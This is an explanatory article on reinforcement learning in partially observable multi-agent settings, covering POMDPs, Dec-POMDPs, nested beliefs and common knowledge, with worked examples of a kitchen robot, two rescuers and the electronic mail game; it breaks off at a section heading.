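# Reinforcement learning in partially observable multi-agent environments: how uncertainty about others' knowledge shapes agent behaviour

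## Agents that see only part of a shared world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the field of artificial intelligence that studies how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. An agent may be a robot, a program or, in many models, a person. Often no agent sees the whole world, and some have seen things that others have missed. Each agent then has to act on guesses about the world and about what the others want and believe.

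Suppose a robot cooks and tidies up in a kitchen, and a person later comes in to fetch a bowl. She did not watch the robot and cannot see inside closed cupboards, so she expects the bowls to be where she left them. If the robot has put them in a different cupboard because it was nearer, the kitchen is as tidy as before, but she goes to the wrong cupboard, only because her belief about where the bowls are is false. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) simulated a kitchen of this kind in *Epistemic Side Effects* to study how a robot's choices affect what other agents know and believe. Describing the mismatch between the person's belief and the bowls' actual location precisely requires a formal model, which is easiest to build first for the robot alone.

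### One agent that sees everything

The state is everything about the environment that determines what can happen next, such as where the robot stands, what each cupboard holds, and which doors are open. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A designer who wants the job done quickly can subtract one point for each action, as Klassen and colleagues did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has seen, and learning means improving the policy.

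The agent's aim is a large total, since a single large reward may cost more later than it is worth. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 today, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry.

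The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there on. Value can differ from immediate reward even in tiny problems. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells in which each step forward succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Only entering the last cell earns a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The value $V$ of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.976. The first cell has a value of about 0.857, although no step out of it earns a reward, because the agent can go on to reach the last cell.

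This model, in which the agent sees the state and the next state depends only on the present state and action, is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the agent knew all the probabilities it could calculate the best policy. Usually it does not, and it must learn from experience. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each standing for the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it nudges the relevant entry towards what it has just found:

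$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right)$$

The last bracket is the new estimate of the entry, calculated as the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate. Klassen and colleagues used Q-learning to find their kitchen robot's policies.

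### When the agent cannot see the state

When the cupboard doors are closed, the robot receives only an observation, which shows part of the state and may contain errors. A closed cupboard looks the same whether it is full or empty. Murphy gives the similar example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation therefore ignores earlier information it may need. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory. It does well enough where little of importance is hidden, but in general the policy has to use the agent's history, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far.

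The name for this model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Garrido-Merchán writes it as the tuple

$$(S, A, O, T, Z, R, \gamma, b_0)$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of states, actions and observations. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $Z(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o$. $R$ is the reward function, and $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. If the agent can see the state directly, $O$ and $Z$ are unnecessary and the model is an MDP.

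Histories grow without limit, which makes them awkward to plan with. A single agent can replace its history with a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the robot has to find the bowls, which are in either the left or the right cupboard, and starts with no idea which, so that each has probability 0.5. It has a sensor that names the correct cupboard 80% of the time. The sensor reads "left". By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "left" is the chance of getting this reading with the bowls on the left, divided by the chance of getting it at all:

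$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

A second "left" would raise the figure to about 0.94, while a "right" would return it to 0.5, its value before the robot used the sensor.

The bowls stayed put in this example. In general the world moves between observations, and the update has to allow for that:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

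The sum on the right predicts the current state from the previous belief. The factor $Z$ then weights each possible state by how well it fits the new observation, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. For one agent that knows $T$ and $Z$, this belief contains everything in the history that matters to the choice of action. Computing with beliefs is hard, however, because they form a continuum even when there are few states, and Murphy calls the computation of the belief and the resulting best policy "wildly intractable". Practical systems use approximations, often a neural network that maintains a running summary of past observations.

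### A second agent

Put the person back in the kitchen and give her observations, actions and rewards of her own. The model becomes a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to work by Hansen and colleagues in 2004 and also uses the name partially observable Markov game. In Garrido-Merchán's notation it is

$$(N, S, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, T, Z, \{R_i\}, \gamma, b_0)$$

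where $N$ is the set of agents and the subscript $i$ marks whatever belongs to agent $i$. There is still only one state. What happens to it now depends on the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents together, and so does each agent's reward. $Z$ gives the probability of the whole bundle of observations that the agents receive at one step, because their errors may go together, as when the same steam blurs two cameras. But agent $i$ receives only its own item from the bundle.

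If every agent receives the same reward, so that one function $R$ replaces the separate $R_i$, the game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP:

$$(N, S, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, T, Z, R, \gamma, b_0)$$

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) gave an early statement of this model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, and noted that with one agent it is a POMDP. Because its members share a reward, a team has a best joint policy, one that earns the highest expected return for everybody. Agents with different rewards may have no joint policy that is best for all of them, so theorists look instead for an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

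In both models, each agent's policy maps its own history to an action (or to probabilities over actions). Neither the robot nor the person can act on what only the other has seen, unless the other shows or tells them. Private information is whatever one agent has observed and another has not.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which agents do best to ignore their private information when the penalty for failing to coordinate is high. Two rescuers are looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each gets a separate signal that is accurate 80% of the time, and must choose a door without hearing from the other. They score 10 together if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the empty one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could expect 6 points. If the penalty is 2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, for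 an expected score of 5.36. If it is 20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, and they do better to always enter a door agreed in advance, for an expected score of 0. The sensors are equally accurate in both versions, but under the heavier penalty the rescuers can't benefit from their signals because neither knows what the other has seen, and so neither knows what the other will do.

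An agent acting alone can replace its history with a belief about the state, because its history contains all the available evidence about that state. When there is a second agent, the first must also predict the second's actions, which depend on a history the first has not seen. Its belief must therefore cover the state and the second agent's history together. The second agent faces the same problem, so each must also consider what the other believes.

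Finding the best joint policy can take an enormous amount of computation. Over three steps, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face seven observation histories (one before it has seen anything, then two, then four), which gives it $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies, and over five steps they have more than four quintillion. No practical algorithm would try them all, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with only two agents, no algorithm can solve every finite Dec-POMDP in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and that the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time.

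These models also apply outside robotics. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) treat a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP. An observation is a prompt, an action is an entire written response, and the history has to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. In one of their tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, two agents start on opposite sides of a damaged gap and have to build a crossing. Each has only its local view and the messages it receives, and sending a message is itself an action. Chen and colleagues note that an agent here has to both reason about the task and infer the other agents' internal states.

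### Belief and knowledge

So far, a belief has meant a set of probabilities. In everyday talk, people also simply believe things, such as the person's belief that the bowls are in the corner cupboard. This amounts to a probability at or very near one. Klassen and colleagues distinguish knowledge from belief only by requiring knowledge to be true. They leave aside other requirements that philosophers discuss, such as good justification.

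It follows that an agent can lose knowledge without changing its mind. Suppose a person puts the bowls in the corner cupboard, and the robot moves them while she is out. She still believes they are in the cupboard, but her belief is now false, so the robot has changed what she knows by changing the state. The definition also has the slightly odd consequence that she could gain knowledge without learning anything. This would happen if she were wrong about where the bowls were and the robot happened to move them to the place she had in mind.

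A better reasoner would have avoided only part of the loss. The update rule above includes a prediction of how the world changes while nobody is looking, so a person who knew that a robot tidied on Tuesdays could become less confident that the bowls were still in the corner cupboard. She would then hold no false belief, but she still would not know where the bowls were. The person in the example stays fully confident because her model of the kitchen does not include the robot.

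### Unsure of what?

An agent that sees only part of a shared world may be unsure of the state of that world, of another agent's goal, or of another agent's knowledge. For example, a robot may not know which cupboard holds the bowls, whether a person has come for a bowl or a spoon, or whether she saw the bowls being moved.

An agent can answer one of these questions and still be unsure about the others. Klassen and colleagues gave their robot a full view of the kitchen, but it remained unsure what the person wanted because her behaviour was ambiguous. If she walks to the corner cupboard, where the spoons are, she may want a spoon, or she may want a bowl and believe that the bowls are still there. A wrong assumption about either her goal or her knowledge can lead the robot to misjudge the other. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) adds uncertainty about capability. It models teams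 of language models as a POSG in which no agent has direct access to what its peers can do, so each has to find out by working with them.

In theory, all this can be treated as hidden state. Garrido-Merchán shows that if the other agents follow fixed policies with finite memories, the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP in which those memories are part of what it cannot see. This no longer holds when the others are learning too, because their policies then change from one episode to the next. Treating everything as hidden state also obscures a practical difference between what a person wants and what she knows. Moving the bowls does not change what she wants for supper, but it can change what she knows, and so can leaving a door open or working while she watches. Reward functions usually depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs, so a robot can make such changes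 without a penalty. The rest of the discussion covers uncertainty about what other agents know and how an agent's own actions change what they know.

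## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

An agent that knows another's policy can predict the other's actions from a belief over the state and the other's history, without modelling what the other believes. Usually the agent does not know the policy and has to infer it by working out which actions the other would consider best. Those actions depend on what the other expects the first agent to do, and so on what the other thinks the first agent has seen. The first agent therefore needs a nested belief, which is a belief about another agent's belief. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, and Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary does for two agents what a belief over states does for one.

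### Two rescuers, two signals

The problem of the two rescuers is small enough to work through by hand. Their signals are 80% accurate, and they share a score of 10 or −10 when they enter a door together. Their score when they split up is $p$, so a penalty of 20 means $p = -20$.

A rescuer whose signal reads "left" is 80% sure that the victim is on the left. Its partner has the same reading only if both signals are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The rescuer is therefore less sure of what its partner has seen than of where the victim is. If both follow their signals, they enter the right door together with probability 0.64, enter the empty one together with probability 0.04, and split up with probability 0.32. Their expected score is

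$$V = 0.64 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-10) + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p$$

This gives the earlier figures of 5.36 when $p = -2$ and −0.4 when $p = -20$. Always entering a door agreed in advance scores 0 on average whatever the penalty. This equals the average score from following the signals when $p = -18.75$, and below that the agreed door scores higher. Each rescuer has four possible rules (follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, always go right), and for negative $p$ no other pair of rules beats the better of these two plans.

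A planner who saw both signals would always send both rescuers to the same door. The signals agree 68% of the time, and the door they indicate is then correct with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, for an expected score of 8.82. When the signals disagree, they tell the planner nothing about which door is correct, and the expected score is 0. The planner's average score is therefore 0.68 × 8.82, or 6.0. Rescuers who each follow their own signal average only $0.32\,p$ less, which is the expected penalty for going to different doors.

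A rescuer may do best to choose a door that it believes is probably wrong. Suppose that $p = -20$, the agreed door is the left one and the rescuer's signal reads "right". If its partner keeps to the agreement, the rescuer should go left, even though it believes that door is wrong with probability 0.8. Going left has an expected score of −6, whereas going right guarantees a split and a score of −20. If the partner follows its own signal instead, the rescuer should also follow its signal and go right, for an expected score of −0.4, compared with −13.6 for going left. The rescuer's belief about the victim is the same in both cases, so the difference in its best choice comes only from its belief about its partner's rule.

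Both plans are equilibria at this penalty, although one is worse for everybody. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that a team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy. If two rescuers started by following their signals and then took turns improving their own rules, they would never leave that plan, since neither gains by changing alone.

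### Beliefs stacked in levels

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, built nested beliefs into the POMDP. Their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, takes the point of view of one agent, $i$, which faces another agent, $j$. Agent $i$ keeps a belief and updates it as before, but the belief now covers interactive states, each of which pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent:

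$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Some models in $M_j$ are crude, such as one in which $j$ chooses every action with equal probability. Others treat $j$ as a rational agent with its own observations, rewards and beliefs, and those beliefs may include beliefs about models of $i$.

To keep the nesting finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start with a level-0 belief, which covers only physical states. An agent at this level treats other agents' actions as noise in the environment. A level-1 belief covers physical states and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 belief adds level-1 models, and so on. In the kitchen, a level-0 person thinks that the bowls are in the corner cupboard and doesn't consider what the robot believes. A level-1 robot has a belief about what she thinks. A level-2 person would consider what the robot thinks she believes, and might interpret an open cupboard door as a hint left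 for her.

The update has to track two things at once. When $i$ is unsure of $j$'s belief $b_j$ but knows everything else about $j$, it becomes

$$b_i'(s', b_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid b_j)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, Z_i(o_i \mid s',a) \sum_{o_j} Z_j(o_j \mid s',a)\, \mathbf{1}\!\left[b_j' = \text{update}(b_j, a_j, o_j)\right]$$

where $a$ is the joint action. Agent $i$ works out what $j$ would do with each belief it might hold, and predicts how the world would then move. It also considers everything that $j$ might have observed and revises $j$'s belief accordingly. Its own observation $o_i$ finally shifts weight towards the combinations that fit. The last factor is 1 when $b_j'$ is the belief that $j$ would reach and 0 otherwise.

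Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. A player who listens hears a growl from the correct door 85% of the time. In the two-player version, each player also hears a creak if the other opens a door, and this signal is 90% accurate. After either player opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door for the next round. If $i$ knows that $j$ has no idea where the tiger is, $i$ can predict that $j$ will listen. If $i$ then hears a growl from the left and no creak, it believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. By the same arithmetic as for the rescuers, it can be only 74.5% sure that $j$ also heard the growl from the left.

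Tracking $j$'s belief is useful because it makes predictions of $j$'s actions more accurate. An agent that treats $j$ as noise expects $j$ to open the left door, listen or open the right door with fixed probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In a three-step game, a level-1 agent that starts out knowing nothing about $j$'s beliefs can estimate these probabilities at about 0.01, 0.97 and 0.03 after one round of listening. It can also infer more from a creak, which suggests that the tiger has moved and that $j$, now as uncertain as anyone about the tiger's location, will listen for the next two steps. Earlier growls then no longer count, and two new growls from one side are enough to justify opening the other door.

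In the I-POMDP, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule out direct "mind control", an assumption that matters for epistemic side effects. An agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something that the other observes. They allow an agent's reward to depend on the other's beliefs, but remark that usually only the physical state will matter. A designer who wanted a robot to care what people believe could therefore include this in its reward function.

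Reasoning about nested beliefs takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers $M$ models of the other at each level has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs to act at level $l$, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the size of the belief space, the exponential growth of possible plans with the number of steps, and the nesting, which makes both of the others worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) addressed the size of the belief space by representing each level of belief with a limited number of samples. Sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of possible plans, so they added a complementary method that substantially eases that problem without removing it. An agent at any finite level may still be surprised by a more sophisticated one,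 and an agent with no limit would have to model the other's model of itself, a self-reference that leads to impossibility results akin to the halting problem.

### Planning for the whole team

Agents that share a reward have another option. They, or their designer, can settle every policy before the task begins, and then nobody has to guess the rules by which the others act. The designer still has to account for what each agent may have seen by the time it acts. The right object for this purpose is the occupancy state, a probability for every combination of a state $s$ and a joint history $h$, meaning one history for each agent:

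$$\xi_t(s,h) = P(s_t = s,\, h_t = h \mid b_0, \delta_0, \dots, \delta_{t-1})$$

Each $\delta_k$ is a joint decision rule, which maps every agent's possible histories at step $k$ to actions. Once the rescuers have received their signals, the occupancy state has eight entries. The four with the victim on the left are below, and the other four mirror them.

| Victim's door | First signal | Second signal | Probability | Score if both follow their signals |
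|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | 0.32 | 10 |
| left | left | right | 0.08 | $p$ |
| left | right | left | 0.08 | $p$ |
| left | right | right | 0.02 | −10 |

Weighting the scores by their probabilities and doubling the total to include the mirror-image case gives $6 + 0.32\,p$ again. A separate belief for each rescuer could not replace this table, because the two signals are related through the door.

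*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) describes a central planner that chooses a joint decision rule at each step and receives no feedback. The current occupancy state and the chosen rule therefore fully determine the next occupancy state. This turns the Dec-POMDP into a deterministic MDP with a single decision-maker, so single-agent methods apply. The occupancy state is a distribution that still accounts for chance events, and it grows exponentially with time and with the number of agents.

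Peralez and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for each planning step. The agents act at the same time, but the planner can choose their rules one after another without any loss. A basic planning step then takes polynomial instead of doubly exponential time, but there are more steps.

An occupancy state is a tool for designing policies and need not be any agent's belief during the task. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) makes this point about games between opponents, where the occupancy state is generally neither public nor accessible to the players during play. A robot working in the kitchen acts on its own history and whatever it and the person can both see.

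### What everyone can see

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that the agents have in common. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each agent rather than an action, because good actions depend on private information that the coordinator lacks. A prescription is a rule that maps private information to actions, such as "enter the door your signal indicates". Each agent then applies its prescription to its own private information.

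Suppose both rescuers hear a radio report about the victim, and each knows that the other hears it. The report is right 80% of the time, as is each rescuer's own signal, and its errors are independent of theirs. A full strategy assigns a door to each of the four combinations of report and signal, so each rescuer has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. The coordinator can consider the two possible reports separately. For each report, it compares 16 pairs of prescriptions, since each rescuer has four, so it compares 32 pairs in total. Nayyar and colleagues use an abstract example with the same counts.

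The best prescription is for both rescuers to enter the door named on the radio and ignore their own signals. It earns $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ for any negative $p$, since the rescuers never split. One public report is worth as much as both private signals would be to a planner who could pool them, whereas at $p = -20$ those two signals are worth nothing if they stay private.

The coordinator doesn't need to exist, because all the agents know the common information and, if they have agreed on a strategy beforehand, each can work out what the coordinator would prescribe. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategy for the coordinator corresponds to one for the agents with the same expected cost, and vice versa. They also show that the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the physical state and all the agents' private information. The coordinator's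 belief over that hidden state is public, and an agent can act optimally based on this public belief and its own private information. If the agents have no common information, the public belief becomes the occupancy state. Some learning algorithms for card games use approximate public beliefs.

The method also avoids the problem of the two equilibria, because the coordinator changes all the prescriptions together. Nayyar and colleagues contrast this with a "person-by-person" search, which improves one agent's strategy while holding the others fixed and can stop at a plan that is not the best for the team. However, the number of possible prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. By Garrido-Merchán's count, three agents, each with eight possible private observations and four actions, have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of prescriptions for a single step.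 The approach therefore suits problems in which most of the relevant information is public.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

None of these reformulations makes the underlying problem easy. When the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and colleagues showed that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Few researchers expect to find one for POMDPs, but nobody has ruled it out.

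Their proof relies on what one agent cannot know about the other. It starts from the puzzle of filling a large square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, which was already known to be NEXP-complete. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The agents lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same correct grid. A single agent that saw both cells could name any two tiles that fit, but two agents that cannot see each other's cells are certain to lose nothing only if their policies contain the same complete solution. For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, the environment chooses the two cells in only 40 steps, but each policy must cover more than a million cells.

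The problem is just as hard when the agents' combined observations would fully reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for three or more agents, and the 2002 journal version of their paper extended the proof to two. Peralez and colleagues point out that with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, and even approximate solutions with a guaranteed error bound are intractable in the worst case.

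Some cooperative problems are easier than the worst case. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) covers a class in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, although the reward still depends on them all. For this class, complexity drops from NEXP to NP, and the best policies do not need the agents' histories. A robot that moves bowls someone else will look for is outside this class, because its actions affect what that person sees. For problems like that, exact methods work only at small sizes, and practical systems rely on approximation or learning, usually without a guarantee of finding the best joint policy.

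### Common knowledge

The radio report was so useful because each rescuer heard it, knew that the other had heard it, and could count on the other to know this too. Write $E\varphi$ for "every agent knows $\varphi$" and $E^2\varphi$ for "every agent knows that every agent knows $\varphi$". Then $\varphi$ is common knowledge, written $C\varphi$, when the whole series holds:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

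For agents that know exactly what their histories establish, an equivalent test avoids the endless list. Two situations are linked if some agent has the same history in both and so cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that a chain of these links can reach from the current one. If both rescuers' signals read "left", the first rescuer cannot rule out that the second's reads "right". A second rescuer whose signal read "right" could not rule out that both read "right". Two links therefore lead from the situation where both signals read "left" to the one where both read "right", so neither signal is common knowledge.

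The coordinated attack problem shows how hard it can be to create common knowledge by sending messages. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy they can beat only by attacking together. The first sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but the enemy may capture him. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that the message got through. The second can send a confirmation, but then he does not know whether it arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires every level in the series above, which has no end.

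No procedure can guarantee a joint attack when messengers may be captured. Suppose there were one under which the generals sometimes attack, never attack alone, and never attack if no messenger gets through. Of all the possible sequences of events that end in an attack, consider one with the fewest deliveries, and suppose the enemy instead captures the last messenger who got through and any who set out later. The general who sent him sees no difference, so he still attacks. Since neither general attacks alone, the other must attack too. This attack involves one delivery fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction. In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses drew the general conclusion that agents who must be certain of acting together need common knowledge, and that messages that may be lost cannot create it.

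An absolute guarantee is a strict requirement. If 99% of messengers get through, the first general could send one and attack at dawn regardless, and the plan would succeed 99% of the time. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, examines what happens when players weigh such risks instead of refusing to take any.

Two players each choose A or B. In the more likely state, *a*, each earns 1 if both choose A. In state *b*, each earns 1 if both choose B. In either state, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2, and all other outcomes pay 0. (Rubinstein's argument needs only that the loss exceed the gain.) Only player 1 sees the state. If it is *b*, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and the computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. In this example, each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each player sees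 only how many messages their own computer has sent.

Consider an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state *a*, as seems sensible. The argument then climbs one message at a time.

1. Player 2's computer has sent nothing. Either the state is *a*, or it is *b* and the first message went missing. The first possibility is more than 99% likely, and player 1 then chooses A, so player 2 should choose A.
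2. Player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and player 2 then chooses A by step 1. Choosing B is therefore worth at most −2 × 0.5025 + 0.4975, or about −0.51. Choosing A is worth 0. Player 1 should choose A, despite knowing that the state is *b*.
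3. Player 2's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more. The reply is slightly more likely to have gone missing than the message that would have answered it. Player 1 is then in the position of step 2 and chooses A, so player 2 should choose A as well.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. Even after twenty messages have arrived, when both players know that the state is *b*, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, they choose A and earn nothing. If the state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium in which each earns 1.

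This collapse depends on who bears the loss, which matters for applying the result to teams. In Rubinstein's game, a player who chooses A in state *b* risks no loss. Suppose instead that both players lose 2 whenever they choose differently, as they would in a Dec-POMDP, and that player 2 chooses B as soon as a message arrives. At step 2, player 1 still expects about −0.51 from B, but now expects about −1.0 from A, because choosing A brings a loss if the message arrived. B is therefore better, and the argument for always choosing A fails at this step. A team that plays this way earns 0.97 on average in state *b*, against 1 under common knowledge. Always choosing A remains an equilibrium, but a team that plans together has no reason to choose it.

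### How many levels do real agents use?

Experiments with people support the objection that nobody reasons twenty levels deep. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 guessing games, each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average won. If everyone reasons without limit, everyone picks 0. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, picks 33, and one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22. The average first guess was about 37. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong fitted a model of limited reasoning to many different games and found that an average of 1.5 steps described the data well. Their model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so with that average, about 22% of people do not reason strategically, 33% take one step, 25% take two, and 19% take three or more.

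The electronic mail game therefore looks weak as a forecast of what people will do. Each further message requires another step of reasoning, and players who stop after two or three steps have no reason to distrust the tenth confirmation. Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2014 that when players reason to a limited depth, their predicted behaviour no longer depends on the very high-order beliefs that drive Rubinstein's result. Two such players can each choose B after enough messages, and so do better than players who reason perfectly.

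The guessing game doesn't show that an agent can leave out nested beliefs. It has no private information, so it measures how many steps of strategy people work through and is only weak evidence of how well they track who has seen what. Misjudging how deeply others reason also leads to worse results, even when they reason only a few steps ahead. When the average guess is 37, the winning number is about 25, so the two-step guess of 22 comes close and the "perfectly rational" guess of 0 does badly. An agent does best when it reasons one step further than the others, so it has to find out how far they reason.

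Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a way of estimating how deeply other agents reason. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others. Their agent starts with an estimate of the average depth of reasoning and revises it after each round. If it starts from 1.5 with the weight of two observations, and then sees four rounds of play at levels 1, 2, 1 and 1, its new estimate is (3 + 5)/(2 + 4), or 1.33. Zhu and colleagues present this as a computable method related to the I-POMDP, but they report no experiments. Their agents all see the state, so they are uncertain about how others reason and what they want, but not about what others have seen. The update also assumes that an agent can tell another's level from its play, although players at different levels may well choose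 the same action.

Agents can also form an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs without working through it level by level. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, study common belief, which is defined like common knowledge but with "believes" in place of "knows". In their example, two agents, *a* and *b*, exchange no messages but take turns looking at a number in a box, and each sees when the other is looking. Agent *a* sees a 2. A hidden third agent then subtracts 1, so *b* sees a 1. Each assumes that the number has not changed and that the other saw the same number. Their beliefs about the exact number differ, but because they watched each other look, both believe that it is below 3, both believe that the other believes this, and so on to any depth.

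This shortcut depends on the assumption that nothing has changed. If the hidden agent had added 1 instead, *b* would have seen a 3. Agent *a* would still believe that the number was 2 and that *b* agreed, while *b* would believe that it was 3 and that *a* agreed. Each would be wrong about the other's belief, and neither would have a reason to check. The same thing can happen to two people if a robot moves the bowls between their visits to the kitchen.

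## How learning agents infer and use what others know

The planners described so far start with a model of the world and, usually, of how the other agents reason. An agent that learns by trial and error often has neither model. It gets its own observations and a reward, and if the reward depends on what another agent knows, it has to infer that knowledge from the other agent's behaviour.

### Remembering what a partner did

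*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a guessing game for two agents, Alice and Bob. Each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees her action but not the number, which he tries to guess. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, but either player can opt out for 0 points. A game lasts 16 rounds, and Bob learns the number at the end of each round.

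Alice's actions have no fixed meaning. She might play A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, or use any of the other 23 one-to-one codes, all equally effective if Bob knows which one she is using. Suppose he meets a new Alice who always signals and whose code could be any of the 24. In the first round he should bail out, because a guess has a one in four chance of being right and an expected score of −0.5. He then finds out which number went with her action. If he remembers it, he can answer correctly whenever she repeats that action, and after three different numbers he knows the whole code. With perfect memory and reasoning, Bob would score about 13 out of 16 on average, but he could do no better than 0 on average if he reacted only to Alice's latest action.

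A learning agent can acquire this kind of memory without being told what a code is. It usually does so with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past observations. Bob's inputs are Alice's actions and the revealed numbers, and his only training signal is the score. Over many games with different Alices, training reinforces changes that help the network retain which number went with which action, because those changes raise the score. Bob then acts on what Alice knows, although no part of his network has to represent Alice or her knowledge.

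Training doesn't always produce a policy that identifies each partner. Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a pool of Alices and tested it with Alices from a separate pool. As the training pool grew, this Bob struggled with the variety of codes and settled on one fixed, general-purpose way of playing. Such a policy is easier to find than one that identifies each partner, and learning can get stuck on it. Ni and colleagues' own method trains several specialist Bobs, each for a group of similar Alices, and a separate network that selects a specialist by inferring the partner's intentions. The two approaches did about equally well with a small training pool, but the specialists did better with larger ones.

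### A network that predicts other agents

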